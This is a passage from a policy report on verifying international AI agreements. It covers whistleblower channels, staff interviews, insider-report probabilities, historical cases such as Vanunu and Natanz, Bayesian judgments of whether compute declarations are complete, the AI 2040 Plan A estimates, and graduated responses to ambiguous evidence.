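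From this evidence, inspectors could conclude that the building had probably housed a large AI cluster. They could only estimate its size, because about 26,000 B200s, which match the computing performance of 60,000 H100s, would have needed the same electrical power. They would have to ask the people who had worked there what the chips had computed.

The state would also have to put the chips somewhere. They could not train anything while in storage, and running them all again would take another 50 megawatts of power and cooling. Even if the inspectors found an empty hall, the visit would have interrupted the project. Analysts could then look for a second site that started drawing power in the following weeks.

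## Whistleblower channels and staff interviews

The technicians who emptied the 50-megawatt hall and the drivers who took the servers away would know where the servers went. If one of them chose to report the violation as a whistleblower, inspectors could learn the new address. Scher and Thiergart expect that states could set up whistleblower programs and staff interviews in less than a year, because neither needs new technology. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research first.

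### Who would know about an undeclared site

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of people who would have information about a hidden cluster, and Wasil and colleagues add local residents. The table shows what these people might report and how a verifier could check it without relying on their word.

| Insider | Possible report | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Location, floor plan and dates of the work | Satellite images from those dates |
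| Electrician | Capacity of the power supply and number of rack positions | Utility records, visible substations and cooling units |
| Supplier's employee | Deliveries of chips or transformers to an unlisted address | The supplier's sales records and the chip account |
| Data center technician | Number and models of chips, or photographs of serial numbers | Factory records of those serial numbers |
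| AI researcher | A training run too large for the declared sites | Meter readings and records from those sites |
| Finance or procurement employee | Payments through an unfamiliar company | Bank and company records |
| Official | An order to leave the site off the list | Documents and other officials |
| Local resident | Truck traffic, guards, fan noise or new power lines | Satellite images and a visit to the area |

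An official's report would be the most complete and probably the hardest to get. A builder's report would be easier to check, because analysts could use the location and date to choose which images to examine. But a builder may not know he has anything to report. If the declaration is confidential, an electrician who wires a hall for 1,000 racks can't tell whether the hall is on it.

### A working channel

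Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees see the parts of the declaration that concern their work. Applied to undeclared sites, their design would work roughly as follows:

1. The employer names the relevant employees. The verifier checks the names against publications and social media, and tests whether the people who appear have the knowledge their jobs require.
2. The employer regularly sends these employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. Every visit lasts equally long, so a long conversation doesn't identify an informant.
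3. Each employee reads the relevant entries on a computer there. One representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen.
4. The verifier asks questions that both sides have agreed on, such as whether the employee has worked at a site missing from the list.
5. An employee who reports a violation describes it in general terms and gives enough detail for an investigation, but hands over no models, data or code.
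6. The verifier looks for independent evidence and pays any reward only after finding it.

Suppose a technician from Northfield spent May installing servers at Eastport. If Eastport is missing from the list of declared data centers on the screen, the technician has found an omission that inspectors at Northfield could have missed.

The visits take place in person because encrypted messaging does not protect people if the state has compromised their computer or a camera covers their desk. Employees under less surveillance could use an anonymous internet service instead. The narrow scope makes the program easier for states to accept, since it separates whistleblowing from espionage. It also restrains the verifier, because staff could tell their employer if an interviewer pressed them for trade secrets.

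The design is weakest for people who work only at the undeclared site, because their employer would also leave them off the staff list. Baker and colleagues answer that anyone the employer does send could report missing colleagues or impostors, but that works only if someone in the group knows about the others. The verifier can also invite suppliers' staff, but TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. If each visit takes 20 minutes of an interviewer's time, seeing 5,000 people four times a year requires three or four full-time interviewers, while seeing 100,000 that often requires almost 70.

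Whistleblower rewards have long been used in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million, and the three received $83 million. The SEC can tie rewards to the penalties it collects, but a state that hides a data center may never pay a penalty, so an AI agreement would need its own fund for rewards. At 2025 prices, the 37,200 H100s in the 50-megawatt hall would cost about $1.2 billion, so a reward of 1% of their value would be about $12 million.

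### The whistleblower article in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation to the coalition or one of its member states. Violations include undeclared data centers, concealed chips and falsified declarations. The protection covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates at risk because of the report. Under the draft, any contract that forbids such a report is void.

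The draft treaty forbids states to dismiss, prosecute, imprison or threaten whistleblowers, or to restrict their movements. Such retaliation violates the treaty, as does revealing a protected identity without authorization. Member states must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, and provide travel documents and safe transit. The draft includes these terms because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear safeguards do not protect informants from their own governments.

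The draft does not include payments to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues mention payments as an option but warn that states may see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

The draft's rule that the technical body must share everything it receives with the United States and China could undermine the promise of confidentiality. If a Chinese engineer told the technical body about a hidden site in China, the rule would seem to require the body to pass the report to the Chinese government. Even without a name, the details could identify the engineer. The engineer could avoid this by reporting directly to another government, since the draft also protects those reports. Exempting whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule would be a clearer solution.

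### What interviews add

Staff interviews can reveal a violation even when no one chooses to report it, because the people hiding it have to tell consistent lies. Suppose an interviewer separately asks ten technicians where they worked in the past six months. Those who were at a hidden site can agree on a false answer in advance, but they will find it harder to agree on details such as who ran the night shift, where they slept and which pump failed. The interviewer can also compare their answers with travel and payroll records. Honest people misremember such details too, so a contradiction is a reason to ask more questions, not proof of a violation.

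Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews would work against people who have practiced their answers. They note that more reliable lie detectors would help, but they do not recommend developing them because of the potential for abuse.

Arms control inspectors already use interviews. According to Scher and colleagues, IAEA inspectors may interview operators during complementary access. Syria's new authorities have also let OPCW teams interview former weapons experts. For AI staff, Scher and Thiergart recommend neutral locations and guarantees of safety. The MIRI draft offers less protection because it allows the researcher's home state to oversee interviews about banned research. An observer could prevent bullying or questions about trade secrets, but overseen interviews can't replace private ones because few people would report their government's secret data center in front of its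 representative.

The draft also suggests monitoring the employment of researchers who have worked on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to monitor a significant share of them. If 40 specialists in large computing clusters left their jobs in the same spring and none appeared at a new employer, the verifier would know whom to ask to interview.

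### How many insiders are enough

A simple model gives the chance that at least one insider reports a violation. If n people know about it, and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each insider has a 1% chance of talking (p = 1%), the chance that at least one talks is 95% with 300 insiders and 26% with 30. The model suggests that a secret known to hundreds of people is very hard to keep, even if 99 out of 100 would never talk.

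Published contributor lists give a rough idea of n for developing a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Newer counts by Scher and colleagues include 470 for GPT-5, and 199 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With p = 1%, the chance of a report would be 94% for GPT-4's contributors and 82% for Kimi K2's.

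These counts are poor estimates of how many insiders a hidden site would have. Companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers. A secret project could also use a smaller team. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

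The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because a state would vet its insiders, watch them and frighten all of them at once. Suppose there is a 60% chance that its controls silence everyone and a 40% chance that they fail and each insider has a 2.5% chance of reporting. The average probability per person is still 1%, but with 300 insiders, the chance of at least one report is 40% instead of 95%. Adding more insiders can't raise it above 40%, because in the other 60% of cases nobody talks.

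Many insiders also know only part of the project. Suppose 300 people work on a hidden site but only 40 know enough to recognize it as a violation. If each of the 40 independently has a p = 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 33%. Showing staff the declaration could help. If it allowed 200 of the 300 to recognize the omission, the chance would rise to 87%.

The timing of a report also matters, because a 1% chance that an employee will report at some point in their career is of little use against a training run that takes four months.

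Automation may reduce the number of insiders. Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems could take over much of the engineering, leaving mainly managers, overseers, and the people who build and maintain the site. Suppose a project employs 170 researchers and 100 builders and technicians, and each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. If AI replaces 150 of the researchers, the chance of at least one report falls from 93% to 70%. The drop would be larger for violations at declared sites, which need no new construction, so researchers make up more of the insiders. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove this training, but the people who removed it could report the violation themselves.

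### Vanunu and Natanz

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. In October 1986 the Sunday Times published his description of an underground plant that extracted plutonium for weapons, along with photographs he had secretly taken there. American experts had visited Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the plant. Before publishing, the newspaper had a nuclear physicist question Vanunu at length. Experts concluded from his evidence that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Later estimates have mostly been lower, around 90.

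Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not filed a false declaration. But Vanunu's case shows that one technician with photographs can reveal what visits to a known site have missed, though this can take a long time. By the newspaper's account, the plant had been running for some twenty years, and about 150 people had access to it. One public disclosure in roughly 3,000 person-years is a rate of about 0.03% per person per year. At that rate, 300 insiders would have about a 10% chance of producing a report within a year. A single case cannot establish a general rate, and Vanunu had neither a safe channel nor a promised reward. Still, his case suggests that a rate of 1% is optimistic for a secret military program.

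The second precedent may not have involved a whistleblower. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The council described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, independent analysts used satellite images to identify it as a probable uranium enrichment plant, and IAEA inspectors saw centrifuges there in February 2003.

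The group credited its own sources inside Iran. Journalists and arms control analysts have since reported that US intelligence already knew about Natanz, and some accounts claim that Israeli intelligence passed the information to the group. No public evidence has settled where the tip came from. The case supports relying on insiders if the group's account is right, but if an intelligence agency supplied the tip, it is an example of national intelligence reaching the public through an intermediary. Either way, the tip was partly wrong about the plant's purpose but gave the correct location, which was enough for others to investigate.

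Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because its safeguards agreement required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by requiring states to declare large data centers before construction starts. An insider who reported an undeclared building site would then be reporting a clear violation.

### What whistleblower laws cover today

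Current AI whistleblower laws do not directly protect people who report an undeclared data center, because the AI laws they support do not require anyone to declare data centers.

The European Union's protection is the broadest. Its Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office also gained its main enforcement powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may apply it late. The AI Office also has a confidential reporting tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* states that the office has seven working days to confirm receipt and normally three months to report on follow-up.

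The AI Act imposes no general duty to declare data centers, so leaving one off a list does not violate it. Developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if they intend to offer them in the EU. An employee who reported a missing notification could also reveal a hidden site. But the act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover some of the sites that other states would worry about most.

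U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but the bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights.

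The bill does not mention data centers or chips, but if Congress later made declarations compulsory, a false one would probably count as a violation of federal law related to AI. The bill defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays for work, so it could also protect an electrician employed by a construction company.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and now in force, requires developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents. The biggest companies must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Any employee may report a violation of these duties. Employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents may also report catastrophic dangers when no law has been broken. Developers may not use contracts to stop those employees from reporting, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

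LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps. The law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety work. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue. None of the duties LawAI describes concerns declaring computing sites. An employee who reported a secret data center would be protected only if the site was connected to another violation or to a catastrophic risk.

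Employees may have a lot to lose even where no government threatens them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which a construction worker with a similar secrecy contract might not get.

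### False tips and punished informants

Rewards and asylum can attract false reports. Before the 2003 Iraq War, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his claims in its public case for the war. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 he admitted he had lied.

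Paying rewards only for confirmed reports reduces the incentive to make up a site. It doesn't stop a rival government from planting a tip to get inspectors into a sensitive building, or a dismissed employee from reporting a site out of revenge. Asylum is harder to make conditional, because an honest informant may have to leave the country before anyone can confirm the report.

The verifier therefore needs to screen tips before demanding access. Suppose it receives 200 tips about sites in one country and 5 are true. If checks of images, sales and power records keep 80% of the true tips and 5% of the false ones, about 14 remain, 4 of them true. That would fit within the MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, but the verifier would miss one real site. It should keep rejected tips on file, because a second, independent report about the same address would make the first more credible.

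Honest informants risk retaliation. Before the Sunday Times published its story, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had made no promise to protect him, but even a treaty commitment might not have helped much, because the same government that had hidden the site would have had to honor it.

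Anonymity also offers less protection when few people know the secret, since a tip that includes a detail known to only four people gives the state four suspects. The verifier can lower this risk by using the tip to find other evidence, such as an old satellite image, and basing its request for access only on that evidence. This takes time and will not always succeed. A better-known informant may be safer abroad, but a state can refuse to let people leave or can threaten relatives who stay behind. The regular visits proposed by Baker and colleagues might give some protection, since the verifier would notice if an employee stopped coming and could ask to see that person.

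## Judging whether the list is complete

A declaration may be incomplete even if the verifier has counted chips at every declared site, balanced the chip account, studied satellite images and interviewed staff without finding an undeclared data center. A site that escaped every search would leave the same results as no site at all. Searches that find nothing can only make a hidden site less probable, so governments have to decide whether the remaining probability is low enough. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept.

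The decision also depends on what the verifier is trying to find. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) asks how large an undeclared training run the system must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. He argues that technical evidence narrows the range of sensible answers, but that the choice within that range is political.

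### How much hidden computing power matters

The IAEA calls its estimate of the nuclear material needed for one bomb a "significant quantity". An equivalent for AI could combine size and time by asking how many chips could finish a prohibited training run before anyone stopped it. Rearranging the earlier formula for training time gives

n = C / (T × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵),

where C is the size of the prohibited run in FLOP and T is the number of seconds that governments need to find the site, confirm what it is and act. The table gives n in H100s.

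| Prohibited run | 30 days to find and stop it | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 130 | 32 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | 13,000 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 |

If governments need 90 days to act, a hidden cluster of 130 H100s is enough to break the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A verifier is very unlikely to find a cluster that small from outside. An agreement that prohibited only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could tolerate hidden clusters of up to 13,000 H100s.

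Time spent debating what to do about an undeclared site delays a response as much as time spent finding it. Suppose analysts find a site 45 days after it starts operating, inspectors need 10 days to confirm it, and governments debate for 35 days. If an agreed procedure cut the debate to 5 days, the total would fall from 90 days to 60, and the smallest cluster that could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would rise from 13,000 H100s to 19,500. Finding the site during construction would be better still. Finding it after the run may be useless. Daley writes that a system that detects the run so late "provides information, not a warning", and a finished model can be copied and moved while inspectors are sealing the chips.

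This standard becomes harder to meet as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement cited earlier, the figure of 13,000 H100s would fall to about 480 after three years.

Another standard is to compare the hidden project with the leading ones. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of advanced chips working for several months, and add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical because frontier projects are approaching that size. They chose the definition to follow the frontier, so the number of chips that matters would rise over time, whereas under the first standard it falls. The first standard suits an agreement that treats a certain capability as dangerous whoever has it, while this one suits an agreement meant to stop a rival from getting ahead.

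### Combining searches that found nothing

Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has an undeclared site large enough to matter. It runs four searches. If the site exists, satellite images have a 50% chance of revealing it, the chip account 40%, power and purchase records 30%, and insiders 50%. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the searches are independent, the chance that all four miss an existing site is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105.

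Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the chance that a site exists even though the searches found nothing. If q is the initial chance and m is the chance that every search misses an existing site, the revised chance is

q × m / (q × m + 1 − q).

With q = 0.2 and m = 0.105, the result is 2.6%. The formula assumes that the searches never raise a false alarm.

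The result also depends heavily on whether the searches are independent. A state might put chips that it bought before the ledger began into a tunnel on a military base, supply them from its own power plant, and employ a small staff under constant surveillance. All four searches would fail, for related reasons. Suppose 30% of hidden sites are like this and the searches work as before on the other 70%. The chance of missing an existing site becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.105 = 0.37, and the chance that one exists falls only to 8.5%.

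| Searches that have found nothing | Chance of a hidden site if the searches are independent | Chance if 30% of hidden sites defeat them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Satellite images | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| Images and chip account | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Images, account and records | 5.0% | 10.1% |
| All four | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Part of this difference arises because the blind spot makes each search weaker on average. But even if each search kept its original overall rate by doing better against the other 70% of sites, the final chance would be 7.3%. However many similar searches the verifier adds, the blind spot keeps the chance from falling below 7%.

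A fifth search with a 50% detection rate and the same blind spot as the other four would lower the 8.5% chance only to 7.8%. Without that blind spot, it would lower the chance to 4.5%, and even a search with a 30% detection rate would lower it to 6.1%. A verifier with money for one more method should therefore choose one that fails for different reasons, even if its detection rate is lower. Repeating last year's searches adds little if they missed the site because of where or how the state built it.

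Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent". That seems optimistic for whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which all rely at least partly on people revealing what they know. A state that isolates and frightens its staff weakens all three at once, as in the earlier model of insiders. But evading one search can increase exposure to another, as when building underground requires more contractors who could reveal the site.

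The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. With the blind spot included, a government that initially put the chance of a hidden site at 50% would still put it at 27% after four empty searches, while one that started at 5% would put it at 1.9%. If both required 90% confidence that the list was complete, the first would reject the declaration and the second would accept it on the same evidence.

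### The Plan A estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published one of the few estimates of how much a state could hide. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centers that both can audit. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. The agreement in the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

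The group assumed that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China, just as competently, begins diverting chips a year before the agreement starts. It then estimated how much of the world's AI computing capacity China could hold at the start without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%. The group's median for the size of a secret project was about 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance of detection.

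In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the beginning of 2029. With that total, the interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and 1.5 million is 0.75% of the total. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100e.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the scenario, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records lead to most of the others, so the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. He infers that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips. This doesn't follow, because the group's interval is a share of world capacity, not China's. By Epoch AI's estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3% of world capacity but a third of China's, so China had about 9% of world capacity. At that ratio, 1.4%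 of world capacity would be about 15% of China's.

The smuggling estimate also suggests that the interval may be too low, since 3% is more than twice its upper end. The comparison is imperfect because the smugglers had several years instead of one and faced weaker enforcement than the plan assumes. But the interval depends on competent American enforcement, and the smuggling shows how much can get through without it.

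Whether 1.5 million hidden H100e would matter depends on whether the standard is absolute or relative. They could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 8 days, so an agreement that prohibited such runs would have failed. Plan A applies a relative standard. In its scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e are used for AI research, which is 200 times as many as the secret project has in the branch where it has 500,000. Alexander reports that, by the group's calculation, a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He concludes that the two countries should achieve what they want from the agreement within that time.

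The group wants AI to progress mainly through more chips and less through better algorithms, because a secret project can copy published algorithms but can't copy chips. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one critic objected that researchers might still discover an algorithm that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. A secret project could then build it with a small hidden stock of chips, however many the declared projects had. Kokotajlo's side answered that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

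*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports a different objection from Tom Davidson. The plan adds large numbers of chips that are barred from the most dangerous research, which he calls "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly switch them to that research if the agreement collapsed. The group is open to a version that limits chips instead of algorithms. But a plan with fewer legal chips would need a more complete list, because the same 500,000 hidden chips would be 2.5% of a world stock of 20 million H100e, compared with 0.25% of 200 million.

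The group thinks other states would very probably discover a secret project with 500,000 H100e, though it is less sure of this without new technology. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that much remains uncertain, but that more research could improve the estimate considerably.

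Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes that the system can work without trust, because each side must still trust the initial declarations, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. The initial declarations matter most for completeness, since any error in them carries into every later calculation of the missing share. The opening stock was also the largest source of error in the chip account. Friedman adds that the plan seeks declarations and equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing capacity in roughly three years, although the group itself says that core work on inspections and monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

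Friedman also cites the group's own estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This makes it less reassuring that a secret project would need a decade. If the agreement failed in its eighth year, the state with the hidden chips would enter the renewed race with eight years of secret work already done.

### Better checks and exposed secrets

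Governments could demand more access to reduce the remaining doubt, but access also has drawbacks. Daley's main example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious locations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. The visits would have provided reassurance but also an opportunity to spy. The sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

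Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. A calculation shows why an expert couldn't have settled the matter. Suppose seismographs record 50 unexplained events in a year, 10 of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. Three visits have a 50% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven have an 81% chance. If only one event is a secret test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%. Seven visits would satisfy a government that feared a series of tests but not one that feared a single test.

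Daley argues from this and other cases that attempts to verify AI agreements can set off a loop. Suppose Northfield's owner reports the site's chip use every day so that the verifier can check for undeclared training. A rival could use the same reports to learn how often the company starts experiments and how reliable its chips are. The owner therefore switches to monthly averages. The verifier becomes less certain, opponents cite the uncertainty as proof that the agreement can't work, and the verifier's government asks for more access. This makes the owner even more worried about spying. AI speeds up the loop because better analysis can extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when the owner handed it over.

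Inspecting suspected undeclared sites can expose secrets unrelated to AI. The owner of Northfield agreed to show inspectors its AI data center, but a suspected site may turn out to be a weapons laboratory. The less evidence inspectors need before entering, the more of these unrelated secrets they will see.

Opponents can also exaggerate a real weakness. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes the dispute over cavity decoupling, a method of muffling a nuclear test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in a given place or what other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban emphasized assumptions that made evasion look easy, while supporters emphasized the difficulties. Opponents of an AI agreement could use the possibility of an underground data center in the same way.

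Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. The first is monitoring that reveals whether a state complies and as little else as possible, with records that let the inspected state check what left the building. For example, a device that reports only yes or no once a month reveals at most 12 bits of information a year through that channel. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this can work across a whole agreement against a determined state. The second is to test claims about evasion under conditions that both sides accept in advance, with independent repetition and published margins of error. A panel that both sides trust would keep the dangerous details secret. An international Group of Scientific Experts did comparable work on nuclear testing for two decades before states adopted its ideas in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

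Arms control history also provides some evidence that states can escape the loop. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a few inspections in 1963, but in 1987 they accepted round-the-clock inspectors at the gates of missile factories. Improved political relations probably explain more of this change than better instruments do.

### The role of national intelligence

National intelligence services can search without the host state's permission, so they may find sites that cooperative checks miss. Baker and colleagues explain that an international inspectorate could not easily replace these services, because states have spent decades building them. States also already face spying from one another, and authorizing an international body to spy on them would add a new risk. Countries with weak services could rely on the rivalry between countries with strong ones, since the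 United States and China each have every reason to expose a violation by the other.

That reliance has limits, because a service that finds a hidden site may keep quiet to protect its source. Suppose all governments start with a 20% estimate that a hidden site exists, and an American service has a 60% chance of finding such a site but would reveal only half of its discoveries. If the service finds nothing, the American government can lower its estimate to 9%. Other countries know only that the United States has accused nobody, so they can lower theirs only to 15%. They would also have to consider that an accusation might be false or politically convenient.

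Governments can also count the same evidence twice. An intelligence service studies satellite images and purchase records too, so if other searches have already used them, its failure to find a site adds new evidence only through its secret sources.

Intelligence also limits how well an agreement can protect a state's secrets. Designers of an inspection can control what inspectors take away, but Daley notes that they can't control what national intelligence services infer from other sources. A state deciding how much access to allow will consider what a rival could learn by combining inspection data with intelligence it already has.

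### What to do when the evidence is ambiguous

A search may produce ambiguous evidence. Suppose the chance of a hidden site is 8.5% after the four searches, and a supplier's records then show that it delivered transformers for 60 megawatts to what the state calls a small workshop. If such a discrepancy turns up in 40% of countries with a hidden site and 10% of countries without one, the odds of a hidden site increase fourfold and the chance rises to 27%, which is too high to ignore but doesn't justify an accusation.

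Baker and colleagues list five responses in order of increasing cost and risk of escalation. In this example, they might work as follows:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, and the state supplies the workshop's electricity bills and a list of its machines.
2. The verifier starts a focused investigation, buys sharper images and asks the supplier who ordered the transformers.
3. The verifier demands a more intrusive check in one place, such as a meter on the workshop's power line or a visit under managed access.
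4. The verifier demands a temporary pause at some of the state's AI clusters until it has an answer.
5. Other states impose a partial penalty, such as withholding some of the chips the country has ordered.

Steps that would do little harm to an innocent state come first because they are justified at a lower probability of a hidden site. Let b be the benefit of taking a step against a state that is hiding a site, and c the harm of taking it against an innocent one. The step is worthwhile if the probability of a hidden site is greater than c / (b + c). For a written question, b may be 100 times c, so a probability of 1% is enough. For a visit that exposes some secrets, b may be 10 times c, which requires about 9%. For a penalty that would do as much harm to an innocent state as good against a guilty one, the probability must exceed 50%. At 27%, the verifier should ask its questions and demand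 the visit but hold off on the penalty.

The verifier may also have to determine who is responsible for an undeclared site, since a company can hide one from its own government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments and cloud providers to report violations they discover. They would normally notice a violation on their own territory or hardware before an international verifier did. If a government promptly reports a company, the company is probably responsible, but a government that stays silent about a site that uses as much power as a town is probably involved.

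States are more likely to follow such steps if they have agreed on them in advance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for lacking this agreement. The plan would put each side's newest computers where the other could destroy them, to deter both from breaking the agreement, but it specifies no procedure for settling a dispute before either side attacks. Radar gives a fairly clear signal of a missile launch, whereas an AI violation might be identified only by a panel of experts who disagree. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, and that openness combined with mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present situation. The danger of a false alarm would remain, and Friedman warns that a government that fears losing its exposed computers may strike first.

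The opposite danger is that leaders explain a finding away. An innocent explanation is tempting because a leader who accepts that a rival is cheating may have to impose damaging penalties or abandon an agreement that took years to negotiate. The AI Futures Project's account of how Plan A could fail imagines cases in which the monitoring works but people misjudge the results. In these cases, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials underestimate a risk because they want their own policy to succeed.

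Findings are easiest to explain away when they arrive one at a time. Suppose five anomalies appear over two years, each independent of the others and only twice as likely if the country has a hidden site as if it doesn't. If the chance of a hidden site starts at 8.5%, any one anomaly would raise it to about 16%, and a leader could reasonably dismiss that anomaly as a billing error or a late delivery. Together, the five multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to 75%. As with rejected tips, the verifier should keep dismissed anomalies and reassess them all whenever a new one appears. An agreement could also require any official who dismisses a finding to write down the innocent explanation and the evidence that would disprove it.
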